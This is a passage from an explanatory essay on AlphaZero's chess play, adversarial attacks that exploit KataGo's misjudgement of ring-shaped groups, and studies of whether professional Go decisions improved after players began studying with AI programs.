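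| AlphaZero won, drew, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, criticised the conditions of the first match in an interview that Illescas quotes. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested. Its memory for storing analysed positions was far too small for that many threads. The fixed minute per move also disabled the part of the program that spends extra time on critical decisions. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reports a similar complaint that in most competitions each side gets a fixed amount of time for the whole game and can divide it as it likes.

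Illescas adds that Stockfish had no opening book. In one well-known position of the Queen's Indian Defence, any book recommends moving a pawn to d5 on move 11, but Stockfish moved a bishop to f6 and was soon strategically lost. DeepMind published ten games, all of them wins for AlphaZero. Stockfish made this mistake in two of them, so those two are poor evidence for the strength of AlphaZero's ideas.

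The later matches dealt with most of these objections. Besides the main match, Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. They also started matches from common human openings and from the openings of the 2016 TCEC. AlphaZero won all of these matches, and it still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth as much thinking time.

The fairer conditions reduced AlphaZero's lead from about 100 Elo points (a 64% score) to about 50 (57%). The hardware remained unequal because AlphaZero used four TPUs in addition to 44 processor cores, although Stockfish could not have used TPUs. The results show that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of early 2018. Stockfish has since replaced its hand-made features with its own neural network, NNUE (Sadler, 2025, *Whole-board play!*).

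### The ideas in *Game Changer*

DeepMind published about 200 more games with the 2018 paper. The English players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's play with what New in Chess calls exclusive access to the DeepMind team. Their book, *Game Changer* (2019), has chapters on several recurring ideas.

AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn (a pawn on the edge of the board) towards the enemy king. If Black exchanges the pawn, lines open for White's rooks; otherwise it can reach h6, where it controls g7 and may restrict a castled king for the rest of the game. Textbooks warn against advancing this pawn when one's own king is behind it, because doing so weakens the king's shelter.

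AlphaZero also gave up pawns and pieces to make its remaining pieces more active. Human players usually sacrifice material when they can see how to win it back or give checkmate, but AlphaZero often did so with no immediate return. The Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge, in its series on the book, describes sacrifices and manoeuvres that people would find "either too costly or too slow".

Restricting enemy pieces is closely related to activating one's own, because what matters is how active a player's pieces are relative to the opponent's. A player whose rook has no useful moves is in effect playing without it. AlphaZero put pieces on outposts, advanced squares from which enemy pawns cannot drive them away. It also exploited colour complexes. A bishop moves only on squares of one colour, so a player who exchanges the bishop that guards the dark squares can become weak on all of them.

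### A queen shut in the corner

All of these ideas appear in one game from the 2017 match. AlphaZero had White and gave up a pawn in the opening. On move 11 it played its queen to f5, where, according to Illescas, leading players prefer a4. The game then went as follows:

1. By move 29, White's rooks stood on d6 and f6, deep in Black's half of the board. A white pawn on e5 protected both, and the rooks blocked the black pawns on d7 and f7. Players usually keep rooks further back at this stage, because less valuable pieces can chase them away. The notes in The Spectator Australia call the rook's position on f6 "very unusual" and point out that White had just exchanged the dark-squared bishops. Since d6 and f6 are dark squares, this made the rooks harder to evict.
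2. Between moves 31 and 42, White pushed its rook's pawn from h3 to h6, although its own king had been sheltering behind it. The grandmaster Raymond Keene calls the last step "very typical AlphaZero".
3. On move 44, White let the black queen take the pawn on e5, then attacked the queen with a rook. It retreated to h8, the corner next to its own king. White was now two pawns behind and gave up a rook for a knight, which Keene describes as Black's only useful active piece.
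4. White's remaining rook returned to f6 and closed the diagonal by which the queen could have left the corner. On move 54, White moved a pawn to g5 to protect the rook.

By the usual point values, Black was now three points ahead, with a rook for a bishop and an extra pawn. But the black king had no legal move, and any queen move would lose the queen for a rook or a pawn. The only other pieces Black could move were the rooks and one pawn on the far side of the board. Black gave up the queen for the rook two moves later and resigned on move 60.

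The restriction meant that Black had to play accurately for a long time, and Stockfish failed to do so. The win was not forced from the beginning, as Illescas gives a line starting with a queen check on move 38 that would have kept the game level.

### Old ideas in new positions

Strong players had seen all of this before. Illescas writes that AlphaZero sacrifices material for long-term advantage "as masters do", and compares one of its knight sacrifices to the style of Mikhail Tal, a world champion famous for sacrificial attacks. The opening pawn sacrifice in the game above was also known, since leading players already had a preferred way to continue it.

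Earlier engines also took account of these ideas. Stockfish's hand-made features included mobility and outposts. After the knight sacrifice that Illescas compares to Tal, another engine, Komodo 11, detected White's advantage after searching for a while, though Stockfish rated the position as balanced. In chess.com's *AlphaZero Chess*, the Russian grandmaster Ian Nepomniachtchi predicted that AlphaZero would change little, because in most situations its moves would be similar to those of Stockfish and Komodo.

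The usual reply is that AlphaZero changed how often these ideas appear and in which positions. Similarly, Go players knew the 3-3 invasion but seldom played it early. A player can know that a rook's pawn may support an attack and still not consider moving it in a given position. In Sadler's example from *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn to h4 in a quiet-looking opening and prepared to move a rook along the third row. One of the moves in this plan took Sadler some time to understand, and none of his engines rated it highly.

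Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation depends more on context than the rule-based evaluations of older programs. This would explain how AlphaZero could share their concepts and still choose different moves. If a program adds a fixed bonus for a well-placed rook, the bonus will be too small in some positions and too large in others. A network can learn that the same rook is worth much more when the enemy queen is trapped.

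Good examples support the claim about positions, but the claim about frequency needs more evidence than a selection of striking games. Testing it would require counting, for example, how often AlphaZero and human players advance the rook's pawn in comparable positions. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study that later taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, provides more systematic evidence of a difference. Its mathematical analysis of the network's activations found that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack. This suggests that AlphaZero did more than repeat what people knew, but it does not show that the new features correspond to the rook's pawn, the sacrifices or any other idea in *Game Changer*.

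## How to tell a better strategy from a self-play error

AlphaZero's play differs from human play, but the difference could count for or against it. A departure can be any of three things:

- An **improvement** gives the player a better result than the usual human move.
- An **equal choice** gives the same result.
- An **unpunished error** gives a worse result, but survives training because the program, playing against itself, never finds the reply that refutes it.

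"Result" can mean the outcome under perfect play or the expected score against opponents who make mistakes, and players care about both. Chess and Go are finite games with no hidden information, so every position has a fixed outcome under perfect play. By that standard, a departure is an improvement only if it changes the outcome, for example from a draw to a win. When AlphaZero shut Stockfish's queen in the corner, Stockfish at one point had a chance to keep the game level. AlphaZero's plan may therefore have been no better or worse than the alternatives under perfect play, and still an improvement in practice.

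### Independent opponents and separate training runs

The most direct test is to play against an opponent developed in some other way. AlphaZero's opponent Stockfish 8 was suitable because people had written its evaluation by hand. But a match compares whole programs, and a strong program can win despite a bad opening. To test a single move, a researcher would start half the games after the program's move and half after the usual human move, with the same players and thinking times.

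Small differences take many games to detect. Suppose that, in a game without draws, the departure wins 52% of the time and the usual move wins 50%. With n games from the position after each move, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.71/√n. At 50 games each, this is ten percentage points, five times the true difference. Reducing it to one point takes about 5,000 games from each position. The 50 games that AlphaZero played with each colour from each human opening could therefore reveal only large differences.

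Researchers can also compare programs that trained separately. If the programs settle on different moves, as four AlphaZero networks did when they split evenly between 3...a6 and the Berlin Defence, the choice probably matters little. If they all settle on the same departure from human practice, as AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero did with the 3-3 invasion, it is unlikely to be chance, though their shared training method could have led them to the same error.

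### Exact solutions

In small parts of the game, a computer can prove a result instead of estimating it. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* for problems about whether a group of stones can avoid capture. Their solver looks for a reply to every opposing move that could affect the result, until some of the stones are safe even if the opponent takes unlimited extra turns. It works out which part of the board matters during the search and ignores moves outside it.

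The test set was 106 problems from a well-known book by the Go master Cho Chikun, and the better of two solvers solved 83 of them within five minutes each. For one problem, the book gives a single correct first move, but the solver proved that another move also saves the group, so the two are equally good if only survival counts. The neural network guiding the solver misjudged the positions after the first two moves of both solutions, but this did not affect the proof, which follows each line to its end.

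In another problem, the solver's alternative also saved the group but left it with less territory, and the book lists that move as a failure. The solver's proof covers only whether the stones live, while the book's answer also takes into account territory, which a player needs in a real game.

A person can also prove with a short argument which side can win a position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues constructed a board on which Black has several separate groups, with two empty points between neighbouring groups. If White plays on one of the two points, Black plays on the other and connects the groups. Once all the groups are connected, they surround a large white group, and Black wins by capturing it. Black can always win this way, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

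Nobody can solve the opening on a full-sized board this way. Even KataGo's opening books for the much smaller 9-by-9 board contain estimates. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most of the lines listed as draws in the 2024 edition remained stable in the new edition, but the evaluations of some other variations changed a lot.

### When players have studied the judge

Because these tests take a lot of work or apply only to small positions, researchers often use an engine to rate human moves instead. The Decision Quality Index, for example, is 100 minus the win-rate points a move loses compared with the engine's best move. Such ratings become circular if the players have studied the engine, because their moves will match the engine's more often whether or not they have improved.

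Suppose two joseki are equally good, but the engine gives one a 50% chance of winning and the other 48%. Before players study the engine, half choose each one, so by the engine's estimate they lose one percentage point on average. Afterwards they all choose the first and lose nothing. Their index for this decision rises from 99 to 100, although nobody is playing better. If the second joseki were actually better, the index would rise even though their play got worse.

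Evaluating a player's moves with a similar engine to the one they learned from does not remove the problem. Leela Zero and KataGo, for example, both learned by self-play with similar networks and search, so KataGo probably favors some of the same moves that a player learned from Leela Zero.

Longer searches make a program's evaluations less erratic. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures tension on the board using KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. Results for this measure remained stable when the researchers varied the main search from 20 to 200 simulations. They are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of shallow search within that range, but the evaluations still came only from KataGo.

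An engine with a different training history is a better check on a strategy than the engine that found it. Researchers can also ignore differences too small for separate engines to agree on, have other programs play out disputed positions, and use exact solutions where they exist. Game results also help if both players had access to the same engines. But if every available engine has the same blind spot, comparing their ratings will not expose it.

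### Training an opponent to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues looked for such blind spots by training a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It learned as follows:

1. The adversary started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and the results of the games.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In normal self-play, a program assumes that its opponent would choose the moves it would choose itself.
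3. As the adversary improved, the researchers gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play against, and later let KataGo search more deeply.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo's raw network passed without removing them. The territory around those stones did not count under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. The value estimate put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% in games that it nearly always lost. Either searching 32 or more simulations per move or adding a rule against early passing stopped this attack.

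The researchers then added that rule to KataGo and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary also beat KataGo when KataGo used search, with or without the added rule. The results below are for KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
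| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million simulations, a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacking program's win rate against KataGo at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

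The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. It ranked at about 17 kyu on the KGS server, a novice's level, and lost to a novice among the researchers. The test against independent opponents is therefore limited, because a strategy can be excellent against one opponent and useless against another.

### The encircling-group attack

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that closes into a ring. The attack has four stages:

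1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, sometimes over more than 100 moves.
4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture of its ring of stones, often until one move before. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring. The moves that would have saved it were simple enough that someone who had played for a few months might have found them.

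David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. To test whether the ring shape was responsible, the researchers broke the ring in a game position by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

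Deeper search helps only in some cases. The researchers tested KataGo on ten positions where it had its last chance to save the game. With 1,600 simulations it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. The search evaluates most positions with the same network, so it treats the ring as safe until it reaches the capture itself.

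### An amateur learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest program available to play on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

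Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 simulations per move, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of his games. Other people later used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, developed by the Chinese company Tencent.

People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before a machine found the attack. People then took up the attack, as they did AlphaGo Zero's early 3-3 invasion. But it is useful only against programs that misjudge rings, since a competent human would rescue the group.

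### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired network. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different version of the ring attack.

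In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against this repair and each of two others. The results below are all for ring attacks. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the project's own summary.

| Repair | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
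| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Self-play from ring positions, including newer attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer network, trained from scratch | 65,536 | 78% |

The two KataGo versions faced different adversaries, so the higher figure for May 2024 does not show that the later version was weaker.

The search for ring attacks also revealed a different weakness. One adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 simulations by inducing it to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this, so one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

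Tseng and colleagues tried to repair KataGo over nine rounds, alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. With a little search, KataGo usually learned to defeat every adversary it had already met. The training made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing power spent on the retrained KataGo, still won 42% of its games. Another adversary, which the retrained KataGo had never met, won 81% of its games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

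KataGo's network is convolutional, so it might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. It reached about the level of the best human players but had the same weakness. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and name self-play as a likely candidate.

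Self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack can also succeed against networks trained without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks for the full-sized board on a million games between strong human players. In tests on 24 of the adversary's games, the attack had a 70% chance of success against the convolutional network and 24% against the one that also contained transformer layers. Rings are rare in human games too, so both kinds of training provide few examples of them.

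The lower figure suggests that the network's design makes some difference. But the test used existing attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that a network can resist known attacks and still lose to an adversary trained specifically against it.

In 2025, Shih and colleagues still counted such attacks among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs. KataGo has continued to train, and its training website announced a large new network in April 2026. The win rates in the table are for networks up to May 2024, so they do not show how well the new one would resist such attacks.

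### Which errors self-play removes

Self-play corrects an error only if the relevant position comes up in training and the opponent finds the reply that punishes it. AlphaGo Zero's early moves at the 1-1 point met both conditions, and the program dropped them. Rings of stones seldom occur, and when one does, both sides overestimate its safety. The opponent probably does not try to capture it, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm their overestimate.

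Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge, in theory, on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Actual programs learn mainly from the positions that their own games reach, so they can abandon human errors that they test millions of times but keep their own errors in positions they rarely see. A related problem arises in the negotiation game Diplomacy, where self-play programs can settle on conventions incompatible with those of human players.

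A program's preference for the 3-3 invasion is more trustworthy than its judgement of a ring of stones, because the invasion arises constantly in self-play. But not every opening gets this much testing. Some variations of the Flying Dagger, a very complicated joseki, require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. KataGo's developers had to add a large collection of these variations to its training by hand to correct its play. Wang and colleagues report that other programs still played some of them badly.

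## Whether professional Go decisions improved after AlphaGo

Professional Go players began studying with self-play programs in 2017, when strong ones first became available to the public. Tournament rules forbid help from a program during a game, so anything the players learned has to show in the moves they choose themselves. Researchers have compared millions of professional moves from before and after this change, and they agree that players now choose moves the programs rate more highly, at least in the opening. It is less clear what caused this and how much of it is better play.

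### Rating a move and dating a departure

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compiled the longest record in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used KataGo to rate the first 60 moves (30 by each player) of professional games from 1950 to 2021, a total of 5,857,513 moves from about 98,000 games.

The Decision Quality Index measures the quality of a move as 100 minus the win-rate points it loses compared with KataGo's best move. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the index is 97. The index doesn't depend on who is ahead, so a move that gives a 22% chance when the best move gives 25% also scores 97.

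The Novelty Index measures how early a game departs from all earlier games in the database. A game's novel move is the first move that completes a sequence with which no earlier game began. The index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game has an index of 50 if its novel move is move 10 and 40 if it is move 20.

The Novelty Index does not measure the quality of a move, so a blunder on move 3 would still score 57. More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 about 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. Many novel moves could be ordinary joseki moves that are new only because the whole-board position is new.

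### Flat until 2016, then rising

Shin and colleagues estimated both indices for each year and each month. Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. They had expected more improvement in the earlier decades.

The one small exception was in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then declined. The researchers speculate that professionals may have found better openings but abandoned them because they could not tell how good these openings were.

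The estimates adjust for each player's own average, so they mainly compare players with themselves in other years. The professionals of 2015 may therefore have played better than those of 1955, even though the line is flat. If each generation started one point above the last and every player then stayed at the same level throughout their career, the adjustment would attribute the whole improvement to the individual players, and the line would stay flat. The rise after 2016 doesn't have this problem, because it shows players improving on their own earlier play.

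The Novelty Index fell slowly for most of the period, as expected, because each year adds games to the record and makes it harder to depart early from recorded sequences. After 2016 the index rose sharply, so players were departing earlier even though the record was larger than ever. This does not show whether their openings also became more alike.

### How much of the rise came from novel moves

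The title of the 2023 study claims that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty". To test this, the researchers used a regression, a statistical model that separates the contributions of several factors. It estimates how the Decision Quality Index depends on whether a move came before or after superhuman programs arrived and whether it was the novel move of its game, adjusting for the player and the move number. In the table, 0 represents an ordinary move from the earlier period.

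| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| Novel moves compared with ordinary ones | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

After the programs arrived, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of win rate, and novel moves, which departed from recorded play, improved by about 1.1 points. Novel moves had been 0.608 points worse than other moves on average, but afterwards they were only 0.093 points worse.

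But the study counts only one of the 60 moves that KataGo rated in each game as novel, the first to create an unrecorded sequence. In an average game, the 59 ordinary moves improved by 0.598 points each, or about 35.3 in total, while the novel move improved by 1.113. Novel moves therefore account for about 3% of the total improvement. If they had improved only as much as ordinary moves, the total would have been about 1.4% smaller. Their share would be much larger if the study also counted every later move as novel, since the longer sequences are unrecorded too.

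Novel moves were also still slightly worse than ordinary ones after the programs arrived. Playing them earlier could not have raised the average directly.

Novelty might still have helped indirectly. A player who leaves the old sequences early may reach positions that suit them better or that they have studied with a program, and may then play better moves. The regression does not test this. Studying with programs may also have separately increased both novelty and decision quality. Shin and colleagues are more careful in their text than in their title, and they leave it to future research to establish whether AI raised novelty and thereby quality.

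### Could players have memorised the moves?

Players could also raise their scores by memorising what the programs play, without understanding why. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this explanation, three for quality and two for novelty.

Researchers left out every move that matched KataGo's best move, about 40% of the total. The quality of the other 60% still rose after 2016. They argue that memorising the best moves cannot explain this improvement, because those moves were excluded.

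However, leaving out the moves that match KataGo's choice can in itself raise the average index. Suppose a player makes three moves that differ from KataGo's choice and lose 1, 3 and 5 points, for an average index of 97. The player then memorises KataGo's choice for the position where they lost 5 points, so that move drops out of the sample. The two remaining moves lose 1 and 3 points, and the average index rises to 98, although the player has only memorised one move. The player may also have memorised KataGo's second choice or a different program's top choice.

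The researchers also split the games into blocks of ten moves and found that decision quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. Nearly every game is unique by move 21, so players can't have memorised an answer to that exact board. This is good evidence that they don't only reproduce whole-board openings. It is weaker evidence against memorising parts of the board, because a player may have learned a joseki that begins on move 25 from a program.

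The researchers also looked at the moves players made right after their opponents first departed from KataGo's choices. These replies improved too, even though someone who had memorised only the best line would have had no prepared answer. But players who prepare an opening thoroughly may have looked up such replies, because analysis programs also show how to answer inferior moves.

The researchers also tested whether players had copied their novel moves from AI. The Novelty Index still rose after 2016 when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose when they added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as novel.

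The value of this last test depends on whether the added games resemble what players study at home. At 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves would be about 10,000 games, a small sample of the possible openings. A program playing itself also chooses moves it rates highly, while a player at home can use it to analyze any idea.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation, which seems right if memorisation means reciting whole openings. But the tests cannot rule out that players memorised many corner sequences and used ordinary judgement to choose between them. Players learned joseki, the standard corner sequences, in much the same way before strong programs existed.

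### Watching AlphaGo and using Leela Zero

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers and Minkyung Kim, studied when the improvement happened. It analysed about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, or about 6,300 games at the average length of 216 moves. It used Leela Zero to calculate the Human-AI Gap, which is how much lower the win rate is after a player's move than after the program's best move. A move with a Decision Quality Index of 97 would have a gap of 3 points.

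Two dates divide the period studied. The first is 15 March 2016, when AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol. From then on, players could see how a superhuman program played, but they could not use the program themselves. In May 2017, DeepMind published 50 more games, which AlphaGo had played against itself. Players argued about the reasons for its moves and could only guess what it would have done in other positions.

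The second date was 25 October 2017, when Leela Zero came out. With an analysis tool such as Lizzie, players could now do the following:

1. They could enter any position, including one from their own games, and see the moves that the program considered promising.
2. They could read off the estimated chance of winning after each of these moves and the continuation that the program expected.
3. They could try a move of their own, see how much win rate it lost, and play on to see how the program would punish it.

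The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's match but fell clearly after Leela Zero's release. A later version of the study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), reports that the gains were in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the gap was about the same as before AlphaGo.

Players had the most to gain in the middle of the game. The gap between their play and the programs' was largest from each player's 31st to 60th moves, then shrank towards the end. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that players found it hard to learn from the programs here because middle-game positions are complex and seldom resemble one another. The gap shrank late in the game partly because there were fewer moves to choose from. The measure itself may also contribute, because once the estimated win rate is close to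 0% or 100%, even a bad move hardly changes it.

### Players in military service

Men in South Korea have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Go players who were serving could play at most about one tournament match a month. They had little free time and no computer powerful enough to run a Go program well. Shin, Kim and Kim used them as a comparison group to test whether access to the programs had caused the improvement.

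After October 2017, the gap fell clearly for players with access but hardly at all for those in service. The researchers then estimated how much more it fell for players with access than for those without.

| Period | Additional fall in the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo's match, before Leela Zero | 0.076 points | 0.133 |
| After Leela Zero's release | 0.278 points | 0.094 |

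The estimate for the later period is large compared with its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the earlier period, the true effect could be anything from an improvement of about 0.34 points to a deterioration of about 0.18. That range includes the later period's estimate of 0.278, so this comparison does not establish that players learned less from AlphaGo's games than from Leela Zero. The main evidence for a difference is the monthly trend, which stayed nearly level until late 2017.

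Military service could also hurt a player's game in other ways, such as leaving less time to practise. To check this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found no clear effect on the gap. The estimate was 0.081 points with a standard error of 0.090, so a moderate effect is still possible. Service after 2017 cut players off from both the software and colleagues who were discussing the programs' ideas.

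Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the programs' "reasoning processes" and not just from seeing their moves. This seems too strong. Leela Zero provides win rates and continuations, but not reasons for its moves that a player could apply elsewhere. Unlike with a collection of AlphaGo games, players could also use it on any position as often as they liked and see which of their own moves were bad. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. An experiment could, for example by showing some players only the win rates and others the continuations as well.

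Using Leela Zero as the standard is a further problem. The gap measures how far players are from Leela Zero, and it began to fall when they could study that program. Players who learned from AlphaGo's games in 2016 may have adopted moves that Leela Zero rates less highly, in which case the measure would miss some of what they had learned.

### The first 30 moves of 25,000 games

In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, a separate team, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), studied 1,241 professionals from several countries. They also used Leela Zero, rating the first 30 moves (15 by each player) of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when an update gave Leela, an older program by Leela Zero's author, a method similar to AlphaGo's.

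Before then, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate per move compared with Leela Zero's best move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less per move, a reduction of about 30%. If the losses added up over a player's 15 moves, the total would have fallen from about 37 points to about 26.

Players also played Leela Zero's first choice more often. The number of errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, fell by 33.7%. The largest single drop in a player's chance of winning shrank by 21.9%.

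Since hardly any professional was cut off from the programs, the researchers compared groups that probably used them to different degrees:

| Comparison | Who improved more | Difference per move |
|---|---|---|
| Players under about 27 and older players | Younger players | 0.203 to 0.268 points |
| China and South Korea with Japan | China and South Korea | 0.230 to 0.315 points |

The figures for countries come from an earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021). AlphaGo had played matches in South Korea and China but not in Japan, and people in Japan searched for it online much less often. Before the programs arrived, players from the three countries had made moves of similar quality, and so had younger and older players. Both comparisons probably understate the effect, because older and Japanese players used programs too.

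Players at all levels improved. Those who had made the worst opening moves improved only slightly more than the best. The bottom two tenths of players improved by up to 49.3%, and the top tenth by up to 44.8%.

The improvement was largest in the opening. Younger players' additional gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 points per move after move 30. Choi and colleagues think programs help most in the opening because it offers the most possibilities and players are least certain there. The 2021 draft adds that a player who plays 100 games against a program will see similar opening moves in all of them, but may see a given middle-game position only once.

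The simpler reason also explains why the gap did not shrink in the middle game, where Shin, Kim and Kim found the largest mistakes. If uncertainty alone determined how much players could learn, they should have improved there too. The simpler reason also fits how Shin Jin-seo, the Korean player ranked first in the world in 2020, described his training. He studied the program's suggestions and used the program to predict his opponents' early moves.

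### When the improvement began

The studies date the improvement differently. The 2023 study of games since 1950 links it to AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and the programs that followed in 2016 and 2017. Choi and colleagues start from Leela's update in February 2017, and Shin, Kim and Kim find little improvement before Leela Zero's release in October 2017.

These accounts are easier to reconcile because the improvement was gradual. One of Choi and colleagues' models assumes that move quality changed at one steady rate before February 2017 and at another afterwards. Quality rose by 0.007 points per quarter before then, and the quarterly rate was 0.116 points higher afterwards. In this model, players were 0.15 points above the old trend in the spring of 2017, 0.39 at the end of that year and 1.31 at the end of 2019. Most of the gain therefore came after Leela Zero's release. A straight line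 cannot show exactly when the rise began, so the model is compatible with a start in either February or October.

The regression in the 2023 study compares all decisions made before superhuman AI arrived with all those made after. If its later period starts in March 2016, the first 19 months fall in the period when Shin, Kim and Kim found almost no gain. The improvement of 0.598 points for ordinary moves would then be an average of early months with little change and later years with much more.

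The delay also suggests that AI helped players more by giving them feedback than by encouraging them to break with tradition. AlphaGo had already provided that encouragement in 2016. Lee Sedol said that its moves made him wonder whether the moves he had known were the right ones. If encouragement had been enough, decisions should have started to improve soon afterwards, but they improved mostly once players could check their own ideas with a program. However, players may also have needed a year or two to absorb what they had seen, and few AlphaGo games were available before May 2017.

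### Other explanations for the improvement

More practice against computers is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself, because Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional level. However, professionals also had little reason to practise against such a weak opponent. A general improvement in training would not easily explain the results either, because it would have had to start around 2017 and help younger players more than older ones, and Chinese and Korean players more than Japanese ones.

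A more serious objection is that the programs used to evaluate the moves resemble the ones players trained with, so the indices may partly measure agreement with the programs instead of skill. South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero, which two of the three studies used to evaluate moves. The increase in matching moves is good evidence that players learned from AI, which is how Choi and colleagues use it, but it doesn't show that the moves players learned were better than the ones they gave up.

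Shin, Kim and Kim analysed a cheating case from September 2020, in which a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match. Her average gap over her first 50 moves was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches. The smaller gap correctly reflected the program's help, but her own skill had not changed.

The fall in large errors is better evidence of improvement than the fall in the average loss. Two programs' evaluations of a good opening move may differ by a point or two, but a move that loses 10 points is probably a real mistake. However, large errors were rare in the opening. Each player made an average of 0.13 in the first 30 moves, or about one in every eight games. If each error lost 15 points, removing all of them would raise the average quality of a player's 15 moves by only 0.13 points. Most of the 0.756-point improvement must therefore have come from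 smaller differences, which depend more on which program evaluates the moves.

The 2023 study evaluated moves with KataGo, which first appeared in 2019, so players who improved in 2017 and 2018 cannot have learned their moves from it. This is only a partial check, because KataGo is too similar to Leela Zero for its evaluations to be fully independent.

Game results do not depend on any program's evaluations, so they can be used to check Leela Zero's ratings. Shin, Kim and Kim found that over roughly the first 150 moves, winners lost 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88, so the ratings have some connection with winning. Large mistakes in fights could produce the whole difference, however, so this does not show that Leela Zero ranks particular openings correctly.

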